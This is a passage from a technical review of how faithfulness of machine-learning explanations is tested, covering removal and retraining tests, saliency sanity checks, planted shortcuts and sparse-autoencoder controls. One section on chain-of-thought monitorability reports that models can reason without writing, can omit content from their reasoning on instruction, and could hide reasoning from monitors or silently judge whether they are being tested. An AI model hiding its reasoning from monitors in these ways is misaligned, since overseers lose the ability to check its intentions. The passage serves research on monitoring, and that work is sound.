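| Counterfactual edit | Change the part of the input that the rationale cites | The prediction does not change | Other evidence supports the same prediction |

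The sentence pair about the stick shows how a counterfactual edit works. If the premise becomes "An adult dressed in black waves goodbye", it no longer contradicts "empty-handed". A network that still predicts "contradiction" was probably not relying on the stick. One can also add a word to the input and, if the prediction changes, check whether the new rationale mentions that word. The hint experiments are a version of this method.

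As the last column of the table suggests, truncation and corruption measure whether the answer depends on the text, which is narrower than faithfulness. Suppose that removing all the reasoning changes 5% of answers on easy sums and 70% on hard ones. The answers to the hard sums then often depend on the text. For the easy sums, the text may still be accurate, but these tests cannot confirm it.

### Problems that models solve without writing

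The main defence of chain of thought rests on that difference between easy and hard problems. If a task is too hard for a model to do without writing, the argument goes, the necessary steps have to appear in the text, and a reader can learn from them even if the text is incomplete. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended reading models' reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour, but accepted that this would miss some cases and that the opportunity might be fragile.

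How much the defence covers depends on how hard a problem has to be before the model needs to write out its reasoning. *Think Fast*, a 2026 study from the research programme MATS, measured this as a time horizon, the time a person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate and no written reasoning. For GPT-5.5 it was a little over three minutes. The horizon had doubled about once a year for six years, and the median forecast was that it could pass seven minutes by 2028.

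It passed that mark within months. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (September 2026) ran the newer model on the same tasks and roughly estimated its time horizon at 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because the model solved nearly everything in the set. The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar jump in mathematics, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026, in Chinese). GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. No model the institute had tested before got beyond about six minutes. In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they had expected.

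AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the result shows what they can do, not how often they do it unprompted.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traced the two abilities to different stages of development. Models that predict text better after their first stage of training, and models with certain changes in architecture, solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make it easier for a model to control the reasoning it writes. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the results for both agree, and the paper predicts that more capable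 models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. OpenAI had already reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, in a model card quoted by The Stack.

The defence still holds for long tasks. A software project that takes a person a day is far beyond a 40-minute horizon, so a model working on it has to put a good deal of its reasoning into words. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that forcing a reasoning model to answer at once is unnatural and may understate what it can do. It also cautions that a model could in principle hide reasoning inside innocent-looking text, much as a selector can hide a rating in the word "the".

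A more basic limit is that even a hard task contains easy decisions, which a model can make without writing out its reasoning. Redwood Research suggests that three minutes' worth of unwritten reasoning might be enough to decide whether to comply with an instruction, or whether a situation looks like a test. Following a professor's hint takes even less. A model may need to write out every line of a long proof, but not why it chose to prove that result. So the text is most informative about how a model solved a hard problem, and much less informative about why it made simple choices along the way, which is where the hint experiments found the omissions.

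## Testing faithfulness by removing features

If a model relied on the words that an explanation picks out, deleting them should change its prediction. Removal tests apply this idea to heatmaps, scored words and extractive rationales:

1. Rank the features by their scores. (An extractive rationale is already a selection, so it needs no ranking.)
2. Remove the top features, or keep only those and remove everything else.
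3. Run the model again and record how far its output changes for the class it originally predicted.
4. Repeat with a control that does not depend on the model, such as an equal number of random features.

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP also hide parts of the input, but they do so to compute scores. A removal test checks existing scores from any method.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The standard names for the two versions of step 2 come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label. If p is the model's probability for its original prediction, then:

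comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 on a full review, 0.35 with the rationale removed, and 0.80 with only the rationale kept. Comprehensiveness is 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.10, which both look good. But removing the same number of random words lowers the probability to 0.60, so 0.30 of the 0.55 drop could come from damage to the text alone. Removing the rationale therefore lowers the probability by only 0.25 more than removing random words does. This difference is approximate because some of the random words may be real evidence.

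To test scores for every word, DeYoung and colleagues took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and averaged the results. These are their figures for film reviews and for the sentence pairs of e-SNLI:

| Scores from | Comprehensiveness, reviews | Sufficiency, reviews | Comprehensiveness, pairs | Sufficiency, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
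| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME did best on all four measures. For sentence pairs, attention's comprehensiveness of 0.105 was barely better than that of random scores (last row), and its sufficiency was worse. Without the random scores for comparison, 0.105 might have looked like a modest success.

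### Deletion, insertion and correlation

A deletion curve plots the model's output as features are removed one by one, starting with those ranked most important. An insertion curve plots the output as features are added to a blank input in the same order. If the ranking is good, the deletion curve falls quickly and has a small area under it, while the insertion curve rises quickly and has a large one. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced both measures along with RISE.

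Suppose a model that predicts star ratings gives "five stars" a probability of 0.90 for a four-word review, then 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 as its words are removed one by one. These five probabilities average 0.40, which is the average height of the deletion curve. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) defines comprehensiveness as the average fall over the same steps, which is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. For any one text, the word ranking with the lowest average deletion curve therefore also has the highest comprehensiveness, so reporting both measures adds no evidence.

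These measures use only the order of the scores. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) defines faithfulness correlation, which also uses the scores' values. The tester replaces random, equal-sized sets of features with baseline values, then computes the correlation across sets between the sum of each set's scores and the change in the output.

For example, four words might have scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Three sets of two words have summed scores of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, and removing each set lowers the output by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 respectively. The correlation between the summed scores and the drops in output is 0.96. Researchers still rank new methods this way, as in *H-Sets* (2026), which looks for groups of pixels that affect an image classifier jointly.

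Doubling every score leaves the correlation at 0.96, even though the scores now predict falls of up to 1.4. But infidelity, the average squared difference between the predicted and actual falls, rises from 0.013 to 0.33.

### Many measures under one name

Different measures can also put the same two explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for every pair among comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. An invented example shows how it happens. A model gives "Not bad. I loved it." a probability of 0.90 for "positive", and two explanations each select one word:

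| Selected word | Probability without it | Probability with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "loved" | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| "not" | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The word "not" is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, while "loved" is better by sufficiency. Both measurements are valid, because comprehensiveness measures what the prediction depends on and sufficiency tests what would be enough to produce it.

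Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure needs to be justified by the setting rather than treated as a neutral technical decision. They consider the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which lists the "principal reasons", and examine one bank's proposal to pick those reasons by their average Shapley-style contributions. The rules and purpose of the notice justified some of the proposal's choices but left others open. Someone who tells applicants which facts led to a refusal has at least a reason to check what happens when those facts change, which sufficiency does not measure.

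*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 362 publications on evaluating explanations without human participants and sorts the metrics into 41 groups. Fidelity, the review's word for faithfulness, is only one of the seven goals those metrics serve. The others are parsimony, plausibility, coverage, continuity, consistency and efficiency. A paper may therefore report good evaluation results after checking only that its explanations are short, or that they change little between similar inputs.

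Even an earlier review limited to the faithfulness of feature attributions covers six metrics. Terminology also varies, and some authors use "completeness" as a synonym for faithfulness, although that is also the name of one of the axioms behind Integrated Gradients. Sarpong and Commey note that studies using the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

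### Why a damaged input is a problem

A more basic problem with all these measures is that they give the model unusual inputs, as do attribution methods that hide parts of the input. The output may change because the input is unusual, even if the removed features did not matter.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on ordinary photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to name the object had survived, so the first network's drop in accuracy is weak evidence of which pixels were informative.

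They also built a small dataset with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, and removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy soon dropped, so the worst ranking appeared to be a good one. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and only informative ones were left to remove.

### Retraining after removal

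Hooker and colleagues turned this into a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The tester computes a heatmap for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains new networks from scratch on the altered images and measures their accuracy. The more accuracy falls, the better the heatmaps. Hooker and colleagues compared the heatmaps with two controls that don't use the network, a random ranking of pixels and a simple edge detector.

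Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random, and often did worse. SmoothGrad did not help. Two variants did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

The full study needed 540 altered datasets, with five networks trained on each. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal with three runs each, for a total of 120 training runs. It used a dataset of tiny images because ImageNet would have required too much computation.

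Another drawback of ROAR, according to *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023), is that it tests a retrained model instead of the one being explained. Suppose a network recognises birds by the head and ignores the wing. A heatmap that marks only the head is faithful, but a network retrained on images without the head can learn to use the wing, and its accuracy will hardly fall.

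*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) also points out that removing pixels can leak the correct label, because a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. If a heatmap follows the outline of a bird, removing the pixels it ranks highest leaves a bird-shaped gap. Random removal leaves no such cue, which may be one reason several methods scored worse than random. The ROAR result is therefore a good reason to doubt those methods, but it does not prove that their heatmaps contain no information about the network.

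The shape of the removed area also affects the retrained network's accuracy. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each photograph in a bird collection, choosing the pixels without any explanation method. The retrained network reached 71% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered, but 28% when they formed one solid rectangle.

They then blurred heatmaps from several methods. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it cannot add information about the network. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the score on ROAD, a variant that removes pixels differently, in 78 of 81.

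This casts some doubt on the two top-scoring methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. Part of their lead may therefore come from the compact shape of their maps. Removing solid random blocks would be a useful extra control for any method that produces compact maps.

### Realistic replacements and equal amounts

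A less compute-intensive remedy is to keep the original model and replace the missing parts with something natural. For text, a language model can propose likely words for each gap, and the tester averages the predictions over several proposals. This takes many more model calls, and Hase and colleagues found in their comparison that infilling can disturb a model more than mask tokens do.

For models that generate text, another problem is how much of the input each method removes. In 2024, Zhao and Shan proposed a "soft" test that keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score and sets the vectors of the other tokens to zero. The test measures how much the next-token probabilities change. It needs no cut-off, such as the top 10% of tokens, but an attribution method that gives every token a high score keeps more of the text.

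*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found that this had distorted the results. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while the gradient methods kept about 20. In the version of the test that keeps important words, where higher is better, random scores got 0.132 and no standard gradient method exceeded 0.089.

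To make every method keep the same expected share of the text, Huang and Chan raise each score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. For example, scores of 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04 average 0.30. If the target is 0.5, then α = ½ gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.5. They repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

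After the correction, random scores came last on average for both language models in the version that keeps important words. In the version that removes them, random scores still beat three of the eight methods on one model and two on the other. Most methods beat random scores only at targets above about 0.5. Huang and Chan cannot tell whether the models need that much context to do the task or whether the methods put the top words in the wrong order. Their correction also does not fix the central fault, because a text with zeroed vectors is still unlike ordinary text.

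### Training the model to accept missing words

The most thorough remedy is to make missing words a normal part of training. Hase and colleagues did this by adding heavily masked examples. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar refined the approach in a procedure with three stages:

1. During fine-tuning, leave half of each batch intact and mask the other half, with a masking rate drawn at random between 0% and 100% for each text.
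2. Mask test texts in the order an explanation gives, and use a statistical test to check whether the model's internal activations look like those for the masked texts used in validation.
3. Compare the model's performance with its performance when random tokens are masked. The explanation counts as faithful only if performance is lower.

The second stage matters because training masks words at random, while masking guided by an explanation removes the most informative words first, a pattern the model may not have been trained on. The check can reveal such a mismatch but cannot rule one out. In the third stage, the tester recomputes the scores after each round of masking. Otherwise, a word that becomes important only after its synonym is masked would keep its old, low rank.

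Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, extend the idea from fine-tuning to the whole of training. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns to restore masked tokens in texts with anything from none to all of the tokens masked, so the mask becomes a trained signal for "no information here". They define an attribution as faithful, for a given set of interventions, if it meets two conditions:

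- Agreement. The change in the logit that the scores predict differs from the observed change by no more than a stated tolerance.
- Validity. Training has prepared the model for the altered inputs.

Ordinary removal tests don't meet the second condition, so their results are weak evidence about the first. With a trained mask, disagreement is evidence against the attribution.

The "not bad" example shows why the choice of interventions matters. Its leave-one-out scores were +1.3 and +0.7, and each is by definition the exact fall from hiding that word alone. Their sum predicts a fall of 2 when both words are hidden, but the actual fall was 0.5. The attribution therefore passes for single words but fails for pairs unless the tolerance is at least 1.5. Steerling-8B also scores input tokens by masking them one at a time, so its scores automatically match the effects of removing single tokens,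 and only removing several tokens together tests them.

The model must be trained this way, which rules out most models already in use. On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. This comparison does not isolate the effect of masking, because the models also differ in data and architecture, and Steerling-8B has an extra component that routes its predictions through named concepts.

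### The advantage of methods that work by removal

Tests that hide parts of the input favor attribution methods that do the same. Zhou and Shah prove that leave-one-out, which scores each word by the effect of removing it, gets the best possible result on two published measures. The first is whether removing the highest-scoring word changes the predicted class. The second is the rank correlation between the words' scores and the effects of removing them, which is always 1 for leave-one-out because the scores are those effects.

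Comprehensiveness and sufficiency have no such simple winner, but a computer can search for one. Zhou and Shah used beam search, which builds a ranking one word at a time and keeps the 100 most promising partial rankings at each step. They compared it with standard methods on a sentiment model:

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |
| Plain gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 |
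| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |

Leave-one-out no longer ranks first on these measures because they remove many words together. LIME and SHAP also evaluate the model on texts with many words missing, which probably helps them. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar likewise found that methods based on masking were generally more faithful than gradient methods on their specially trained models. This may be because masking no longer confuses the model. However, the methods and the test still both mask the input, so the result does not show that these methods are better for other purposes.

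Zhou and Shah ask why people who define an explanation's quality by a measure don't simply search for the explanation that maximises it. The usual objection is that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it. Zhou and Shah used beam search to find high-scoring explanations and found no strong evidence that it exploited quirks of the model. The explanations also did well on several other tests.

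Hase and colleagues report less reassuring results. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, their best search method reached a comprehensiveness of 72.8 points for ordinary models, but only 47.8 for models trained on masked inputs. They attribute the difference to ordinary models' unfamiliarity with the altered inputs, which makes it easier to find a set of words whose removal sends a model's confidence to an extreme. Part of a high score on an ordinary model may therefore reflect how easily unfamiliar inputs disrupt the model.

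## Testing explanations where the right answer is known

Removal tests are hard to interpret because nobody knows which features the model used. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a case in which they know part of the answer. For example, a network's heatmaps should change if researchers erase everything it has learned, and they should be bright over a hospital tag if researchers train the network to rely on that tag.

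### Randomising weights and labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of a trained ImageNet classifier with random numbers in 17 stages, starting with the layer nearest the output. After each stage they recomputed the heatmaps and compared them with the originals. Their measures included rank correlation, with and without the signs of the scores, and structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. Structural similarity is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

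| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient, Grad-CAM | The map changed |
| Guided backpropagation, alone or multiplied by Grad-CAM | The map barely changed |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | The bird was still visible, but the signs of the scores were scrambled |

The last row shows why the signs matter. Suppose four pixels have scores of 4, −3, 2 and −1 before randomisation and 4, 3, −2 and −1 afterwards. The rank correlation is 1 when the signs are ignored but only 0.2 when they are included. A heatmap drawn from absolute values would look the same before and after randomisation.

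Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the measure. Adebayo and colleagues count it as passing, but by structural similarity, its maps for this network stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation.

A companion test used networks trained on shuffled labels until they had memorised over 95% of the labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, and Integrated Gradients still showed the digit's outline.

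### Why an edge detector can look like a good heatmap

Some saliency maps resemble the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using any model. Adebayo and colleagues traced this resemblance to the way convolutional networks are built. A single row of pixels can show the effect. Suppose the brightness values are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. An untrained network computes ReLU(2 × right − left) for each neighbouring pair and adds up the results.

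Every pair gives a positive value except the one at the edge, where 2 × 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.4 becomes 0. The gradients for the four inner pixels are therefore 1, 2, −1 and 1. They differ from 1 only at the edge, although the network has learned nothing. People who see the outline of a bird in such a map may assume that the network recognised the bird.

Multiplying gradients by the input has a similar effect. Black pixels always score zero, so even random gradients produce a picture of a white digit on a black background.

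### What a pass or a failure means

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that these results depend on the images. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a correct map for the trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may well do the same. The two maps can then match even if the method depends on the network's weights.

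They designed tasks in which only part of the image determines the label. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. In another, they combined two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these tasks, since its maps highlighted the relevant object for trained networks but both objects for networks with random weights. They showed this with example maps rather than similarity scores, but the difference is easy to see.

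This only partly vindicates guided backpropagation. Yona and Greenfeld compared trained networks with completely random ones. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) randomised another ImageNet network from the top layer down, and randomising the upper layers again hardly changed the method's maps. Both results can hold if a network learns to ignore baboons partly in its lower layers. The maps would then show which objects the network responds to, but not how its upper layers choose a class.

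A method's score can also depend on the network's design. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) scored four methods on three object detectors. Guided backpropagation got 7 points on EfficientDet-D0, the same as the other methods, but 1 on Faster R-CNN. Guided backpropagation changes the gradient only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so there it reduces to the plain gradient. The scores rest on visual judgements of 15 detections, but the point about ReLUs does not depend on them.

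A failure is therefore evidence against a method only for the network and kind of image tested, and Chaszczewicz likewise warns against treating it as evidence against the method in general. We learn even less from a pass, because maps that point to the wrong pixels can also pass. For example, if the pixels of every gradient map were shuffled in the same way, the maps would be wrong but would still change with the weights.

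### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can test whether a map points to the right pixels by training a network to use a cue they have chosen. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network gave the expected label for 97% of backgrounds shown without an animal, so it had learned to use the background.

Researchers compared maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that was bright over the background and dark over the animal. Structural similarity was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 methods. It was below 0.08 for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the two best methods in the ROAR retraining test. But when the researchers weighted the ideal map by each method's own scores for the empty background, every method reached at least 0.78, and VarGrad scored highest, at 0.98. The second comparison is lenient because each method's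 scores help determine the map it is compared with. Even when the cause of a prediction is planted, the ranking of methods depends on what the researchers accept as a correct map.

The maps did not help detect another fault, wrong labels in the training data. After the researchers mislabeled 10% of the training images, the maps for those images looked much like those from a network trained with the right labels, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99.

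Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the case where the user does not know what to look for. They trained networks to estimate bone age from x-rays of hands, and added a hospital tag to the images of children before puberty. To confirm that a network relied on the tag, they added the tag to images from other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to "pre-puberty". The prediction had to switch more than 85% of the time for a shortcut network and less than 10% of the time for a normal one.

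These are the structural similarities for three of the four attribution methods:

| Maps compared | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged x-rays, with an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged x-rays, with the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut and normal networks on untagged x-rays, with each other | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

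When the tag was in the image, all the methods highlighted it (first row). But they also gave it substantial weight in the network that ignored it, much as the methods did in the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues. Guided backpropagation was the best at finding the tag, but also the most prone to highlighting it when the network ignored it.

The last row simulates a user who doesn't suspect a shortcut and looks only at untagged x-rays. The gradient maps of the two networks differed, but a user with only one network has no second map for comparison, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the image. A method that can confirm a suspected shortcut may therefore miss one the user doesn't already suspect.

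This scenario is demanding because a user with access to the training images could come across the tag there. Lapuschkin and colleagues had not suspected the source tag on horse pictures, but found it by examining many pictures that carried it. A shortcut without a clear location is harder to spot. When Adebayo and colleagues blurred the background instead of adding a tag, the attribution methods worked poorly even when the user knew about the blur. Concept activation vectors detected the tag and a striped pattern with fewer false alarms, but only if the user thought to test for those features. The vectors also missed the blur.

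For text, the same paper cites work by Bastings and colleagues, who found that the best attribution method depends on the task and the kind of shortcut. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that how easily interpretability tools detect a behaviour planted in a language model depends strongly on the training method used to plant it. A tool that succeeds on one planted behaviour may therefore fail on a behaviour that arose by accident.

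### Synthetic scenes

Computer-generated images offer another kind of known answer. CLEVR-XAI, by Arras, Osman and Samek, uses rendered scenes of simple solids with questions such as "What colour is the small sphere?" The software that drew the scene also records which pixels belong to the sphere. If a heatmap's positive scores total 80 and 60 of that falls on the sphere, its accuracy is 60/80 = 0.75.

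FunnyBirds, by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, is a dataset of cartoon birds assembled from parts. A tester can render the same bird without its beak and measure how much the class logit falls. This avoids covering the beak with a grey patch, which could itself affect the network's output.

The CLEVR-XAI masks mark what a person would need to see to answer the question, which may differ from what the network used. If most small spheres in the training data were red, a network could answer "red" without using the sphere's pixels, and a faithful heatmap would then get a low score. Removing a part, as in FunnyBirds, avoids this problem because it measures the effect on the network. Results on either dataset may not carry over to photographs, as Chaszczewicz points out for synthetic benchmarks in general.

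### Stability

If two photographs look the same and get the same prediction, people expect similar explanations. A common measure takes the largest change in the explanation E over small changes to the input:

instability = max |E(x′) − E(x)| / |E(x)|, over all x′ within a small distance of x

A deliberate search for the worst change is a harsher version of this test than random noise. Adebayo et al. cite attacks by Ghorbani et al. and Kindermans et al. that manipulate saliency maps.

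Kindermans and colleagues also proposed a test with an exact answer, called input invariance. Suppose a network computes f(x) = 2x. Someone adds 1 to every input and adjusts the network to compute 2z − 2, where z = x + 1. The output doesn't change, so the explanation shouldn't either. At x = 3 the gradient is 2 in both versions, but gradient times input changes from 2 × 3 = 6 to 2 × 4 = 8. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero changes in the same way, unless the user also moves the baseline to 1.

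Stability is worth checking but should not be the goal, because a stable explanation can still be wrong. A method that always highlights the middle of the picture has an instability of zero, and an edge detector is fairly stable too. The gradient in the earlier example is unstable, swinging between 0 and 2, yet it is correct because each value is the function's true slope at that point.

### Random controls for sparse autoencoders

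Newer tools, such as sparse autoencoders, need the same controls. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers often judge these features by having a language model describe what activates each one, then testing whether a model can use the description to recognise text that activates the feature.

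Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models and on copies with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the automated descriptions of the autoencoders' features worked about equally well for both versions, but the gap was wider for the smallest models. In a further control, where each token got a new random vector every time it appeared, scores fell almost to chance.

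Features from a random transformer may be easy to describe because the model still passes on information about which token it is reading, so a feature can respond to just one word. Heap and colleagues therefore used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models but stayed low in random ones. Heap and colleagues accept that autoencoders may capture more from trained models than from random ones, and conclude only that the usual scores do not prove it.

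Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. Its encoder decides which features are active, and its decoder gives each feature a direction. These are the results for one design on the model Gemma-2-2B:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Finding a concept with one feature | Editing a fact |
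|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder random and fixed | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Encoder random and fixed | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the random baselines match trained autoencoders. No single baseline comes close on every measure. The trained autoencoders were significantly better at explaining variance in all 30 comparisons, at finding concepts in 21 of 30, and at editing facts in 20 of 30.

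The strongest baseline is also less random than it sounds. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, so it can still reach a similarity of up to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with some learned direction. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The results still support the smaller claim that a high score on these tests does not show that an autoencoder found the model's own features.

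Artificial data supports that claim more directly. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features. Three of four autoencoder designs explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one found only 3. The fourth recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, the fourth design recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7–9%, mainly the most common ones.

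Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that two widely used benchmark scores could fall as training progressed, wrongly ranking less trained autoencoders higher. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder and then test the features on pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, such as a plain or a striped belly. A "striped belly" feature should switch on only for the striped one. Of the measures they checked, only their own reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones.

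The control has to be hard enough to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, found that every concept it tested easily beat a control with shuffled values, because shuffling destroys the smoothness that even untrained networks produce. The study therefore used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as controls. Another check is to retrain the autoencoder with a different random seed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that many features do not reappear, but that those that do carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text.

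### An order for the tests

The cheapest tests come first, and a method that fails one may not be worth taking further.

1. **Repeat the explanation with a new seed and a slightly altered input.** If it changes, check whether the model's output or gradient changed as well. If neither did, the cause is probably sampling error, and more samples should help.
2. **Randomise the weights from the top layer down.** If the map stays the same, try an image with two objects of which only one matters. If it still stays the same, the map mostly reflects the image or the network's design, so don't use it to debug this model.
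3. **Plant a shortcut like the one you are worried about, and confirm that the model uses it.** If the explanation misses it, a clean explanation of the real model is no evidence that such a shortcut is absent.
4. **Show the same cue to a model that ignores it.** If the explanation highlights the cue anyway, treat a highlight in the real model only as a reason to remove the cue and run the model again.
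5. **For a sparse autoencoder, repeat the evaluation on a random transformer and on an autoencoder with random parts.** If the scores are similar, they don't show that the features came from training, and a harder test is needed, such as changing one attribute at a time.

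## Testing explanations with human annotations and human users

Researchers compare an explanation with the parts of the input that people mark as evidence, or measure whether people do a task better with the explanation. The two results can differ, since a heatmap can match people's marks without giving them any information they need.

### Overlap with what people mark

For text, annotators mark the words that justify a label, as in the ERASER datasets. In the invented review "A gripping, beautifully acted film with a weak ending", they might mark "gripping", "beautifully" and "acted" as reasons for the label "positive". If an attribution method gives its highest scores to "gripping", "acted", "film" and "ending", the two lists share "gripping" and "acted".

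- Precision is the share of the explanation's words that people also marked, 2/4 = 0.50.
- Recall is the share of the marked words that the explanation includes, 2/3 = 0.67.
- F1 combines the two: 2 × 0.50 × 0.67 / (0.50 + 0.67) = 0.57.

Four words picked at random from these nine would have an average precision of 0.33, so 0.50 is a modest result.

The usual test for images is the pointing game. People draw a box around the object, and a heatmap counts as a hit if its brightest pixel is inside the box. The method's score is the share of its heatmaps that are hits. A stricter test, like the one in CLEVR-XAI, uses an exact outline of the object, called a mask, and measures the share of the heatmap's total weight inside it.

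In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues published *Does Explainability Transfer?*, a benchmark of 13 methods on eight vision models with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They ran the pointing game for every method that worked on a given model, and the mask test for six gradient and Grad-CAM methods. These are some of the results:

| Test and method | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | ViT-B/16 (standard transformer) | Swin-B (windowed attention) | EfficientViT-B2 (linear attention) |
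|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Pointing game, VarGrad | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Pointing game, plain gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
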